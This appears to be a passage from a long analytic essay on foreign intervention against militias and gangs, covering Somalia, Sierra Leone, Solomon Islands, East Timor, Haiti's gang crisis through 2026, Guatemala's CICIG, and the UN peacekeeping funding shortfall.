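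Within weeks, the UN force was fighting Mohamed Farah Aidid, the strongest militia leader in Mogadishu. On 5 June 1993 his men killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers after an inspection of a weapons store. The UN tried to capture him, and in July American helicopters attacked a house where his allies were meeting, killing dozens of people, including clan elders. Many Somalis who disliked Aidid now saw the foreigners as another faction. After a battle on 3 and 4 October killed 18 American soldiers and hundreds of Somalis, the United States announced that it would leave. The rest of the UN force had left by March 1995.

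Sierra Leone's mission nearly failed in the same way. A 1999 peace agreement had given Revolutionary United Front (RUF) rebels posts in government, and the UN sent peacekeepers to help carry it out. In May 2000 the RUF took about 500 peacekeepers hostage and moved towards the capital, Freetown. Hegre and colleagues cite Sierra Leone as a place where violence dropped steeply once the UN arrived, but that account omits the mission's near collapse.

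About a thousand British soldiers landed in Freetown that month to evacuate foreigners, then stayed to secure the airport and support the government's forces. Britain then retrained the army, and a British officer ran the national police. The UN force grew to about 17,500, Guinea's army attacked the RUF from the other side, and UN sanctions hurt Charles Taylor, the RUF's patron in Liberia. More than 70,000 fighters from all sides had disarmed by January 2002, when the government declared the war over.

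In Solomon Islands, a South Pacific country of about 450,000 people, militias took control of the government. In June 2000 the Malaita Eagle Force, with help from members of the police, seized the police armoury, detained the prime minister and forced him to resign. Armed men extorted money from the treasury, and many joined the payroll as special constables. The country still held elections, so an outside observer could easily have counted it as a working, if poor, democracy.

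Australia at first refused to intervene but changed its mind in 2003. After Solomon Islands Prime Minister Allan Kemakeza asked for help, his country's parliament passed a law giving the foreign personnel their powers. The Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI) landed on 24 July with about 2,200 people, mostly soldiers, from Australia, New Zealand and other Pacific countries. Police led the operation, and the soldiers were there mainly to deter resistance. The most feared militant, Harold Keke, surrendered within three weeks, and people handed in thousands of guns. RAMSI also arrested police officers and put foreign officials in the finance ministry, which cut off the militias' income.

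| | Somalia, 1993–95 | Sierra Leone, from 2000 | Solomon Islands, 2003–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest force | Nearly 30,000 | About 17,500 UN troops, plus the British | About 2,200 |
| Personnel per 1,000 residents | About 4 | About 4 | About 5 |
| Opponents | Aidid's and other clan militias | The RUF, with a patron in Liberia | Small militias with no foreign patron |
| Local consent | Militia leaders' consent broke down | The elected government's; the rebels' came and went | Government, parliament and most of the public |
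| Time to order | Not achieved | About 20 months | Weeks |
| Cost | $1.6 billion | $2.8 billion for the UN mission to 2005 | About A$2.6 billion by 2013 |
| Years later | Still divided | Elected governments, but an attempted coup in 2023 | Elected governments, but riots in 2006 and 2021 |

The three forces were about the same size relative to the population, so size doesn't explain the different results. Consent and the strength of the opposition explain them better. In Sierra Leone and Solomon Islands, the troops backed a recognised government against groups that could not count on much public support. Somalia had no government to back, and the UN made an enemy of one contender without being willing to defeat him.

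RAMSI is the best example of outsiders rescuing a government from militias, but it would be very hard to repeat in a large country. It cost well over A$5,000 per resident in its first ten years, and the same spending per head in Congo would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Despite RAMSI's spending, the results were fragile. Rioters burned much of the Chinatown district in Honiara, the capital, in 2006, while RAMSI was still there, and Australian police and soldiers had to return after more riots in 2021.

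### The United Nations as the government of East Timor

In all three countries, the foreigners helped a local government or hoped one would emerge. Outsiders can also govern a territory themselves, as the UN did in Kosovo, Eastern Slavonia and East Timor. Indonesia had occupied East Timor since 1975. On 30 August 1999, 78.5% of voters chose independence, and militias backed by the Indonesian army responded by killing more than a thousand people and burning most of the territory's buildings.

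Indonesia consented under heavy pressure to an Australian-led force, which arrived in East Timor in September 1999, and the militias fled across the border. The Indonesian officials who had run the territory left too. On 25 October the Security Council gave a new UN administration all legislative and executive power, including authority to run the courts. Its head, the Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Vieira de Mello, could make laws by signing them.

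The UN had to build a state in East Timor almost from nothing, and very few Timorese had ever held a senior post. The first judges were law graduates with no experience as judges. Many foreign officials spoke none of the local languages. Jarat Chopra, who resigned as head of the UN's district administration, complained in *The UN's Kingdom of East Timor* (2000) that the organisation was ruling like a monarch and shutting Timorese people out.

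The administration gradually shared its power. It set up an advisory council in December 1999, and the next year it formed a cabinet with equal numbers of Timorese and foreigners. In August 2001 voters elected an assembly, which wrote a constitution. East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002, about two and a half years after UN rule began. UN troops and advisers stayed on after independence.

In 2006 East Timor's new army dismissed nearly 600 soldiers, more than a third of the force, who had gone on strike. Soldiers and police fought each other in the capital, dozens of people died and about 150,000 fled their homes. The UN had created both forces, but neither had strong ties to the state as a whole. Australian troops came back, and a new UN mission stayed until 2012.

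Timor-Leste, as the country is now known, has since changed governments peacefully through elections several times, and it joined the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in October 2025. It is probably the best result of full international government. But it had unusual advantages. Its armed opponents had left the country, most people supported independence, and the resistance movement already had trusted leaders.

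### The case for longer outside rule

In *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States* (2004), James Fearon and David Laitin argue that the use of outside troops and administrators should become more regular. They believe that civil wars persist mainly because weak states can't police their own territory, so small rebel bands can survive for years. If that is right, a ceasefire and an election won't be enough, because the state will be just as weak afterwards. Someone else would have to supply policing and administration until the state can.

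They call the result "neotrusteeship", a mixture of foreign and local government. Unlike in the old empires, several states and organisations share control, usually with a UN mandate, and they want to leave as soon as they can. It is hard to find countries willing to take on such a mission. Suppose a collapse costs each of a hundred countries $100 million a year through refugees, crime and lost trade, and a mission would cost $2 billion a year. The world would gain $8 billion a year from a mission that ended the harm, but any country that paid for it alone would lose $1.9 billion. Olson's volunteer guard faces the same problem in a society of a million people. Yoo likewise expects states to intervene less than they should.

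Fearon and Laitin propose that a country with a strong interest of its own take the lead, as Australia did in the Pacific, while the UN coordinates and supervises. They also want the rescued state to start paying part of the cost from its own taxes, so that its leaders have a reason to build a tax service instead of depending on the mission for money. They accept that some countries might not return to full sovereignty for a very long time. Admitting this is more honest than promising a quick exit, but it makes it harder to win support from the voters who would pay for the scheme and the people it would govern.

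Stephen Krasner (2004), in *Sharing Sovereignty*, proposes a narrower arrangement, in which a recognised government would sign a contract with no fixed end date that lets outsiders help run one institution, such as a court or the office that collects oil revenue. The government would remain sovereign in law because it agreed to the arrangement. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, which tried people accused of war crimes, had both foreign and local judges.

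A government that can sign such a contract can usually break it. In return for World Bank support for a pipeline, Chad promised to spend most of its oil revenue on reducing poverty. Once the oil was flowing, it changed the law to free up money for other uses, including security, and the Bank ended the arrangement in 2008. A recognised government also has to sign the contract, so it may be useful before a government collapses or after one is restored, but it can't help much in between.

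### Letting countries recover alone, or fail

Jeremy Weinstein (2005), in *Autonomous Recovery and International Intervention in Comparative Perspective*, argues that outsiders sometimes prevent the recovery they want. He points to Uganda, Eritrea and Somaliland, where movements that had won or survived a war built working governments with little outside intervention. Like the European rulers Tilly described, a rebel army that needs the population's taxes and recruits has to offer something in return. Peacekeepers can halt the fighting before any side has offered the population anything, and aid lets the leaders on each side ignore the public.

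Fortna's results give Weinstein some support, because a clear victory cut the risk of another war by 70–90%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on for the years after the Cold War. One side also has to win first, which has still not happened in southern Somalia. Weinstein's examples of success also look weaker now, because Eritrea has not held a national election since independence and Museveni still rules Uganda.

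In *Let Them Fail* (2004), Jeffrey Herbst argues that some states never controlled their territory, and that other governments keep treating them as states by recognising whoever holds the capital. He says those governments should be willing to withdraw that recognition and deal with whoever provides order, including in new states such as Somaliland. In December 2025, Israel became the first UN member to recognise Somaliland.

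Yoo agrees that many borders don't match workable states, but he wants powerful countries to intervene more, by enforcing bargains between local groups and accepting new borders where necessary. He doubts that trusteeships or international bodies can fix failed states without troops and money from powerful countries. East Timor fits his view, since Australian-led soldiers made the UN administration there possible.

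Redrawing borders can create a new state as weak as the old one. South Sudan separated from Sudan in 2011 with wide international support, and by the end of 2013 it was in a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Herbst's proposal would also reward any armed group that could hold a region for long enough, although refusing to recognise such groups hasn't stopped them from ruling. Withdrawing recognition from a government that controls little more than its capital seems safer than promising statehood to its rivals.

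### Rulers whom nobody local can vote out

Colonial powers also said that their rule was temporary and for the good of the people they governed. After the First World War, the League of Nations put former German and Ottoman territories under "mandates", which its founding treaty described as a "sacred trust of civilisation". The victors ran them much like colonies. The UN Charter replaced the mandates with trusteeships, but Article 78 bars the UN from placing a member state under trusteeship, because members are supposed to be equals. Somalia therefore could not become a UN trust territory, even after its government collapsed.

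The deeper objection is that foreign administrators answer to the people who appointed them rather than to the people they govern. In Bosnia, an international High Representative gained the power in 1997 to impose laws and dismiss elected officials, and dismissed about 60 politicians and officials in one day in June 2004. Bosnians who had voted for some of them could not reverse the dismissals. The office still existed in 2025, thirty years after the war. UN staff also have immunity from local courts, so when peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, the victims could not get compensation from the organisation in court.

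Defenders of foreign administration reply that the alternative is often a militia that nobody elected either. That is a good reason to accept foreign rule in an emergency, but it weakens with each year that the administrators stay and local people become able to govern. East Timor's voters had at least chosen independence before the UN arrived, and they had an elected assembly within two years. Solomon Islanders had more control, because their elected parliament authorised RAMSI by law and could review its powers every year.

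## International action against criminal rule: Haiti and Guatemala

Solomon Islands' militias had no foreign patron and little public support, which helped a small foreign force to disarm them. Haiti's gangs have worked with politicians and businessmen for decades. The research network GI-TOC, in *Brokers and patrons* (2026), describes the gangs as "neither insurgents nor revolutionaries" and argues that raids and arrests won't get rid of them while the money and patronage behind them remain. Foreign governments have responded in Haiti mainly with armed force. In Guatemala the United Nations instead used investigators, whose work brought down a president.

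### Why a gang may have little to gain from peace

Rebels usually want things a peace agreement can give them, such as ministries, self-rule or places in the army. But gangs make their money from a weak state. Haiti's gangs live on extortion, kidnapping, piracy, drug trafficking and tolls on the main roads, and a competent police force would reduce all of these. Many gang leaders could also expect murder charges if the courts started working again.

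The gangs' patrons have also had reasons to keep them operating. International Crisis Group's *Haïti : démanteler l’alliance meurtrière des gangs* (2025) traces this patronage to François Duvalier, who used hired thugs to win the 1957 presidential election and then turned them into a militia. Since the early 2000s, politicians have bargained with neighbourhood gangs for access to the slums at election time. The gangs turned out voters or, when the count looked bad, destroyed ballot boxes. In return they received generators for street lighting, minor government jobs and eventually cash and guns. Business owners hired them to guard their own firms or sabotage competitors.

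In recent years the gangs have stopped taking orders from these patrons and now work with whoever supplies money and weapons. They have also become more political, so they differ less from rebels than they used to. The main alliance calls itself a party, wants allies in the next government and seeks a general amnesty. But an amnesty would protect the gangs' leaders without requiring them to give up their income.

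### Haiti from 2021 to the Kenyan mission

Gunmen murdered President Jovenel Moïse at his home on 7 July 2021. Ariel Henry became acting prime minister with the support of foreign diplomats. The gangs used the succession struggle to take more territory. Henry asked for a foreign force in October 2022. No country offered to lead one until Kenya did in the summer of 2023, and the Security Council authorised the mission that October.

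A Kenyan court ruling then delayed the deployment. At the end of February 2024, Henry flew to Nairobi to settle the legal agreement. On the day he arrived, gangs in Port-au-Prince, the capital, attacked the airport, the ports, the presidential palace and police stations, and more than 4,000 prisoners escaped. Henry could not get home and agreed to resign, and a transitional council took over in April. The gangs had forced out a head of government without trying to govern the country themselves.

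The first Kenyan police landed in June 2024, twenty months after Henry's request. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that the mission never reached 1,000 of its 2,500 authorised personnel and received $113 million of the $600 million it needed. It seized the home of Jimmy Chérizier, the gangs' best-known leader. But according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Report highlights challenges Haiti mission faces in battling gang control*, GI-TOC found that the mission struggled to challenge the gangs' hold on important parts of the city. The Haitian authorities gave the mission little help. International Crisis Group (2025) found that infighting had paralysed the transitional government.

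### Whether a slow intervention united the gangs

Until 2023 most of the capital's gangs belonged to one of two rival coalitions, the G9 and the Gpèp. After Kenya's offer, Chérizier warned that both sides would fight Kenyan police if they came into poor neighbourhoods shooting. A month later he announced a joint front called Viv Ansanm, "living together" in Haitian Creole. The members soon began fighting one another again because of the murder of a gang leader, but their leaders kept talking in a shared messaging group. International Crisis Group attributes the continued contact largely to their fear of the coming mission.

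The gangs' later behavior fits that explanation. They reduced their attacks when the Kenyans arrived in June 2024 and resumed them in October, once it was clear that the mission was short of people and equipment.

There are also reasons to think the gangs would have formed an alliance anyway. Their leaders had discussed one since 2018, and local mediators arranged truces between rival gangs from late 2022, well before Kenya's offer. Viv Ansanm's stated aim was to overthrow Henry, which the gangs had reason to attempt with or without the Kenyans. But Henry had already asked for foreign troops by the time of the first truces. The threat of intervention most likely sped up an alliance that was already forming, and perhaps kept it together in its first months.

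Hirshleifer's contest formula shows how much an alliance between gangs can matter. In an example with invented numbers, three gangs have forces of 20 each, the intervening force has 40, and decisiveness is 3. The intervener would win 89% of the contested territory against one gang at a time, but only 23% against all three together. To regain 89%, it would need a force of 120, three times its original size. By late 2025, the Haitian gang alliance Viv Ansanm had between 12,000 and 20,000 members, about 3,000 of them heavily armed, according to Crisis Group's experts.

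The delay probably did more harm than the announcement. Solomon Islands' militias also knew that foreigners were coming, but they had only weeks to prepare. A mission that needs a public vote, volunteers and donations can hardly arrive by surprise, but it could arrive faster if the troops were ready before the vote. Article 43 of the UN Charter was meant to make this possible but has never been used.

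### The Gang Suppression Force and the Salvadorans

On 30 September 2025 the Security Council replaced the Kenyan-led mission with a larger Gang Suppression Force. China, Russia and Pakistan abstained (Charles, 2025, *The UN’s new force won’t save Haiti from the gangs*). The force has a more offensive mandate and a UN office to handle its supplies, but it still depends on governments volunteering troops. By December 2025, 18 countries had promised troops, according to the Miami Herald's *Killing Haiti gang members is short-term solution; groups must be dismantled*.

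Chadian soldiers were due to replace the Kenyans between April and October 2026. *Gang Governance and State Erosion in Haiti* (Perkins, 2026) reports that about 1,000 personnel were in Haiti in May. HaitiLibre announced the force's operational launch in October, a year after the Council's vote. At the end of that month, the force still had far fewer troops than planned, according to The Rio Times' *Haiti Anti-Gang Force Gets 600-Ton Airlift* (2026).

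By then El Salvador had also sent its own troops. On 18 October four Salvadoran members of the UN-backed mission went missing after a gang ambushed them outside the capital. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, sent 100 special forces soldiers to look for them, then about 1,000 troops within ten days of the ambush (AsiaOne, *El Salvador rushes some 1,000 troops to Haiti after gang ambush*, 2026). The total later reached 2,500. A single willing government had moved much faster than the countries that volunteered for the Security Council's force. But Bukele reportedly wanted these troops to answer to a Salvadoran commander, outside the UN-backed force, so the Council has little say over what they do.

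| Force | Authorised | Pledged | Present | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan-led mission, 2024–25 | 2,500 | 1,000 from Kenya, others from several countries | Fewer than 1,000 | $113 million of $600 million needed |
| Gang Suppression Force | 5,500, plus 50 civilians | Troops from 18 countries | About 1,000 in May 2026 | $151.3 million pledged to the UN trust fund and $113.2 million received by December 2025 |
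| Salvadoran contingent | Sent by El Salvador | – | 2,500 in December 2026 | – |

The Salvadorans began their first major operation on 2 November, against two gangs on the plain north-east of the capital. A month later they entered Carrefour by sea, a large suburb that gangs had held for more than two years. Bukele announced that his troops had taken back a power facility and the coastguard headquarters (Dominican Republic Post, *Salvadoran troops in Haiti seize critical infrastructure from gangs*, 2026). The coastguard base had been the last place in Carrefour under state authority, so the troops reinforced it rather than retook it. The intervention is popular with many Haitians but has not yet produced lasting territorial gains.

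Six forces now fight the gangs, according to a Haitian Times count reproduced in *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* (Carroll, 2026). They include the UN-backed force, the Salvadorans, the police, a small army, an environmental guard that has largely escaped state control, and about 200 contractors working with a prime minister's task force. The contractors work for Vectus Global, a firm owned by Erik Prince, who founded the security company Blackwater. The police have shrunk from 13,196 officers at the end of 2023 to around 10,000, and the government has cut recruits' training from seven months to less than four.

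Crisis Group examined this arrangement in its November 2026 report *Force in Pieces*. According to Montero's *Haití carece de un plan estratégico para enfrentar a las bandas armadas*, the report found poor coordination, corruption and no strategic plan, with foreign interests setting the priorities. When separate forces choose their own targets, one may clear a district that no other force has agreed to hold, and looting may follow, as it did in eastern Congo.

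According to Le Nouvelliste's *Entre progrès et périls, l'urgence de ne pas perdre le cap…* (2026), Haiti's security forces are much better placed than they were at the start of the year. Killings may also have slowed, although the UN's yearly counts don't all use the same definition.

| Period | People killed | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,183 | 182 |
| 2023 | 4,789 | 399 |
| 2024 | 5,601 | 467 |
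| January to September 2025 | 4,384 | 487 |
| Three months of 2026 | 1,167 | 389 |

The last figure, from *Haiti Security and Crime Explained 2026* (Mendoza, 2026), covers only one quarter, and a single massacre can change a quarter's total a lot. Territory shows less improvement. Perkins put the gangs' share of Port-au-Prince at over 90% in May 2026, and Reuters put their share of the capital region at more than 80% in December, but these estimates cover different areas, so they can't show a trend.

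Haiti's political situation has worsened. The transitional council's mandate ran out in February 2026, leaving Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé and his ministers in charge. Haiti last held elections in 2016. The authorities postponed the next election from August to December 2026. Xinhua's *Haiti delays presidential election to July 2027* (2026) reports that they then postponed it again, to 18 July 2027.

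### Deaths in drone strikes and police operations

Most of the killing in Haiti now happens during security operations. CounterVortex's *New international 'Gang Suppression Force' for Haiti* cites a UN human rights report that recorded at least 5,519 deaths between March 2025 and mid-January 2026, 3,497 of them (63%) during operations by the security forces. Many of those killed in the operations were presumably gang members, but the total includes bystanders.

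Crisis Group found that the prime minister's task force had killed more than 200 people with drones by December 2025. That September, a drone strike in the Cité Soleil slum killed at least eight children while a gang leader was preparing to hand out presents. The UN recorded 281 alleged summary executions by specialised police units in 2024. Without working courts, no independent body establishes whether the dead were gang members.

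Even an accurate strike on gang members may kill children. The UN children's agency estimates that up to half of Haiti's gang members are minors, and armed groups' recruitment of children rose by 70% in 2024. Most gangs are based in crowded slums, so Crisis Group expects that a campaign for complete victory would be long and kill many civilians.

### The dispute over negotiating with gangs

International Crisis Group recommends using force against Haiti's gangs first and negotiating only once the state is stronger than them. The state could then offer lighter punishment to gang members who disarm and cooperate, but not a general pardon. Diego Da Rin, the group's Haiti analyst, told the Miami Herald that military supremacy without dismantling the gangs would be "little more than a pause in the battle".

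Fils-Aimé has said that the state will not negotiate with criminals. Most Haitians firmly oppose talks, and their experience gives them good reason. Around 2020 the government's disarmament commission encouraged gangs to unite because it thought one leadership would be easier to bargain with. Nine of them formed the G9 and attacked the gangs that refused to join. The truces of 2022 and 2023 reduced fighting between gangs, but kidnapping, extortion and rape remained widespread.

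Gangs can stop shooting at each other and still rob residents, so a useful agreement would have to cover crimes against residents. It would also have to bind many separate leaders, because no one commands the Viv Ansanm alliance. UN experts reported "violent fractures" in the alliance in October 2026 (Coto, 2026, *Report offers new insight into Haitian gangs as general election looms*). These divisions make the gangs easier to defeat one at a time, but they leave the state without a single negotiating partner and expose residents to new turf wars.

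Refusing all talks isn't a complete policy either. Aid workers already negotiate with gangs to reach people, and businesses do so to stay open. Crisis Group's sequence seems the most sensible option, but it depends on a military advantage that the state still lacked in December 2026.

### Guatemala's commission against impunity

Guatemala's problem in the mid-2000s was different because its state had not collapsed. Networks that had grown out of military intelligence during the civil war of 1960–96 had moved into smuggling, drug trafficking and the theft of public money. These networks had allies among the police, prosecutors and judges, so almost nobody expected a murder to end in a conviction.

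Guatemala's government and the UN signed an agreement in December 2006 to create the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG, from its Spanish initials), which began work in September 2007. Guatemala's Constitutional Court had rejected an earlier plan that would have let foreigners prosecute cases on their own authority, so CICIG could only join cases alongside Guatemalan prosecutors. It could also investigate, propose laws and seek the dismissal of obstructive officials. Guatemalan police made the arrests, and Guatemalan judges tried the cases.

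CICIG's first major test was a political crisis that nearly brought down an elected government. In May 2009 gunmen killed the lawyer Rodrigo Rosenberg, who had left a video blaming President Álvaro Colom for his death. Crowds demanded that Colom resign. CICIG traced telephone calls and payments and concluded in January 2010 that Rosenberg had arranged his own murder. Its investigation protected the government from a crisis that soldiers could not have resolved.

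The largest case began in April 2015, when CICIG and the prosecutors exposed a customs fraud in which importers paid bribes for lower duties. It was called La Línea, after the telephone line importers rang to arrange the deals. Wiretaps led investigators to Vice-President Roxana Baldetti and then to President Otto Pérez Molina, a retired general. Huge peaceful protests followed. Baldetti resigned in May. Pérez Molina resigned in September, after Congress removed his immunity, and was jailed to await trial. In 2022 a court sentenced each of them to 16 years in prison.

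CICIG had helped identify about 70 criminal networks and obtain around 400 convictions by the time it closed. It also left Guatemalan prosecutors with tools they could use without it, including a special prosecutor's office, wiretapping rules and secure courts for dangerous cases.

Guatemala's murder rate fell from about 45 per 100,000 people in 2009 to about 22 in 2018. In *Saving Guatemala's Fight Against Crime and Impunity* (2018), Crisis Group estimated CICIG's share of this decline by comparing Guatemala with a weighted mix of Latin American countries that had resembled it before 2007. It concluded that Guatemala's rate had fallen by an average of 5% a year while the comparison countries' rate rose by 1%, and that CICIG had helped prevent more than 4,500 murders in ten years. Guillermo Trejo and Camilo Nieto-Matiz later used a similar method and also found a sustained reduction.

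At a cost of roughly $15 million a year, that would be about $33,000 per life saved, compared with $1.3 million in the peacekeeping simulation by Hegre and his colleagues. The comparison makes CICIG look cheaper than it was, because it leaves out what Guatemala spent on its own police and prosecutors. The method also can't separate CICIG's effect from that of other changes in Guatemala at the same time, such as the arrival of a determined new attorney general in December 2010. Murders rose during CICIG's first two years, which suggests that it needed capable local partners. Even if CICIG deserves credit for only a tenth of the estimated benefit, it was still cheap, at about $330,000 per life saved.

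### How the government under investigation ended it

CICIG's mandate lasted two years at a time, and Guatemala's president had to ask for each renewal. Jimmy Morales, a television comedian, won the presidency in 2015 with the slogan "neither corrupt nor a thief" and at first supported CICIG. In January 2017 prosecutors arrested his brother and son on fraud charges, but a court later acquitted both. That August, CICIG and the attorney general asked for Morales to be stripped of his immunity so that he could be investigated over his party's campaign funds. Two days later he ordered CICIG's head, the Colombian jurist Iván Velásquez, to leave the country.

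The Constitutional Court blocked the expulsion, so Morales waited. On 31 August 2018 he announced, with military officers standing behind him, that he would not renew CICIG's mandate. Army vehicles drove past the commission's offices the same day. He then barred Velásquez from returning after a trip abroad. The United States had been CICIG's most important supporter, but under President Trump it did little to defend the commission. CICIG closed in September 2019.

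Guatemalans who had worked with CICIG suffered badly for it. The next attorney general, Consuelo Porras, dismissed the head of the special prosecutor's office in 2021, and dozens of prosecutors and judges fled abroad. In 2023 her office tried to overturn the election of Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate. He took office in January 2024 after months of protests led by Indigenous groups, so the voters who had supported CICIG still had some power.

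Other governments in the region have ended commissions of this kind. Honduras let a similar commission, backed by the Organization of American States, expire in January 2020 after it investigated members of Congress. Bukele, whose soldiers now fight Haiti's gangs, ended El Salvador's commission in 2021.

### Reaching the people behind the gangs

International interventions in Haiti have relied on force and barely touched the gangs' patrons. UN experts found that political and economic actors were still backing gangs in 2026, according to Coto's account of their report. In *Beyond the Output Trap*, de Bard (2026) points out that nobody has faced justice for the murders, more than five years ago, of Monferrier Dorval, the head of the Port-au-Prince bar association, and the activists Diego Charles and Antoinette Duclaire. If soldiers kill a gang leader but leave his patron alone, the patron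 can pay someone else.

Foreign courts and sanctions can reach some patrons, because wealthy Haitians often have homes and bank accounts abroad. Judges in Florida have given life sentences to several men who plotted Moïse's murder, while Haiti's own case had not come to trial by late 2025. But a foreign court can hear a case only if it has some link to the court's own country, and sanctions rarely let victims hear the evidence in public.

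A commission like Guatemala's could fill part of this gap in Haiti, though not while gangs hold most of the capital. Investigators could not safely interview witnesses in Carrefour, and the country has too few working courts and secure prisons to try or hold the people they charged. Haiti also has no functioning parliament to pass the necessary laws. Chatham House (2026) recommends temporary decrees on the most urgent security matters, which a later government could easily cancel.

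Needing the host government's consent would be a problem in Haiti too, but Haiti's government depends on foreign troops far more than Guatemala's ever did. In return, the countries that send troops could demand an independent commission whose mandate outlasts the next election. They would have to demand it early, because a government that no longer needs the troops can send the investigators home.

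## What happens when many governments fail at once

Haiti has struggled to get a few thousand foreign troops even though almost every other government still works. If thirty governments lost control in the same year, many would need at least as much help, and the countries that usually send it might need their soldiers to guard their own capitals.

Help between states works like insurance, which fails if everybody claims at once. Suppose 20 countries could send troops, a rescue needs five of them, and each has a 10% chance in any year of being in too much trouble to help. If their troubles are unrelated, the chance that fewer than five can help in a given year is below one in a trillion. But if a single cause disables all 20 together one year in ten, each country's risk is still 10%, and the chance that no country can help is also 10%.

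The world also has few peacekeepers. Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn (2026), in *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025*, counted 78,633 people in all such operations worldwide in December 2025. At four per 1,000 residents, roughly the ratio in Somalia and Sierra Leone, they could cover about 20 million people, the population of Chile, but only if they left everyone they protect now.

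### Nuclear war, pandemics and the break-up of an empire

Researchers discuss several events that could bring down many governments at once. These events would affect police, public-sector pay and communications differently, so armed groups could take over more easily after some than after others.

| | Police | Pay | Communications | Who could still help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Dead or without orders in the cities hit | Stops where banks and ministries are gone | Blast and electromagnetic pulses can disable power and telephone networks | Countries outside the war, if they can feed themselves |
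| Severe pandemic | Sick, or at home with their families | Continues at first, then tax revenue falls | Work as long as enough technicians do | Few, because the disease reaches every country within months |
| Break-up of an empire | At work, but unsure who commands them | Late, or worth little because of inflation | Mostly intact | Most of the world |

A nuclear war could ruin countries that no bomb hit. The climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a war between the United States and Russia would block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Their worst case for a war between India and Pakistan was more than two billion deaths. Other scientists think much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Even a far milder famine would give governments a strong reason to keep their food and soldiers at home.

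Covid-19 was a mild example of how a pandemic can disrupt policing and peacekeeping. In April 2020, nearly a fifth of New York City's uniformed police were out sick, even though the virus killed only about 1% or less of the people it infected. The United Nations suspended most troop rotations for about three months to avoid spreading the disease. A virus that killed a tenth of the people it infected would presumably keep many more police at home, including healthy ones.

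### How late payments shrank UN peacekeeping

Problems much smaller than a collapse can weaken joint action, as the United Nations' finances show. The General Assembly approves a budget, officials divide it among the 193 members, and each member has 30 days to pay its invoice. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* explains that a country's share depends on factors such as its national income, income per person and debt. The Security Council's permanent members pay a higher rate for peacekeeping. The United States owes about 26% of the 2026–27 peacekeeping budget and China nearly 24%, so two governments are supposed to provide about half the money.

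The dues are compulsory, but the UN can't collect them by force. Under Article 19 of its Charter, a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, though a permanent member would keep its veto in the Security Council. Since 1994, American law has capped the country's payments at 25% of the peacekeeping budget, so its debt tends to grow even when it pays all the law allows. Recently it has paid much less. In April 2026, Security Council Report (2026), a research group that follows the Council, saw no sign that the United States had paid its peacekeeping dues for the financial year that began in July 2025.

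UN missions had started that year $2 billion short. In October the Secretary-General told each mission to save 15% of its annual budget (UN News, 2025). A quarter of the budget year had already passed, so the missions had to save about 20% of what remained. A UN official quoted in TRT World's *UN to cut quarter of peacekeepers worldwide amid funding shortfall* expected 13,000 to 14,000 troops and police to go home. By December the UN had 18% fewer personnel in the field than a year before. Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn found that this was the largest yearly drop of the decade and linked it directly to the unpaid dues. Headquarters was also short of cash, and it borrowed $250 million from a reserve fund to pay its staff that September, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026).

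The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *UN Peace Operations Gone Broke* points out that the missions shrank even though the Security Council had not changed their mandates and the General Assembly had not amended their budgets. The UN has a small insurance scheme in which missions with cash may lend to missions without it, according to casquebleu's *The contingency plan for peacekeeping financing, explained*. This works when one mission is short of money, but it can't do much when all of them are short.

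When the loans run out, the UN delays repaying the countries that supply the troops, most of which are poor. Uganda, Nepal and Bangladesh supplied the most soldiers to peace operations at the end of 2025. Protesters had brought down Bangladesh's government in August 2024 and Nepal's in September 2025, yet both countries kept thousands of soldiers abroad because their armies had stayed intact. A split in either army would probably have ended that country's contribution.

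An old accounting rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to give members credit for unspent money, even if it had never received that money. Suppose the budget is 100, members pay 80, and the UN spends 75 to be safe. Under the old rule it owed them 25, which came off their next bills. The General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, a decision that Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) dates to 30 June 2026. In the same example, the UN would now owe only 5, the unspent money it holds in cash. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis* reports that the change cut the credits due over the following year from $1.5 billion to about $320 million.

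UN members still owe these debts. *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that by October they also owed $4.1 billion for peacekeeping, about four-fifths of a year's budget. The United States had paid $827 million in September but still owed more than $4 billion across both budgets, according to *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

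The American treasury was working and could have paid, so this case does not test simultaneous failure and probably understates the danger. Regional forces would be a weak substitute because they also depend on others for money. African regional organisations had 29% fewer personnel in the field at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. Two missions had closed or changed form, and European money that once went only to African operations now faces competing demands.

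### What people do when authority vanishes

If no outside force is coming, much depends on how ordinary people behave. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli helped found the Disaster Research Center in Ohio in 1963, and its teams have studied hundreds of earthquakes, floods and other emergencies. They found that neighbours do most of the early rescue work and that people share food and shelter with strangers. Panic and mass looting were rare, and most of the thefts that did happen were done in secret.

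Officials often expect the public to panic in a disaster. *Elites and Panic* (Lee Clarke and Caron Chess, 2008) uses "elite panic" to describe leaders who fear public panic, cause it, or panic themselves. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, the mayor of New Orleans ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop search and rescue and deal with looters while people were still trapped by the flood. Days later, police officers shot at unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge and killed two.

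A police strike in Brazil was much grimmer. In February 2017 relatives of the police in Espírito Santo, a state of about four million people, blocked the gates of their barracks to demand better pay. Brazilian law bars patrol police from striking, so the blockade gave the officers an excuse to stay inside. The police union counted more than 120 killings in the first week, in a state that normally had three or four a day. People also looted shops, some of them openly.

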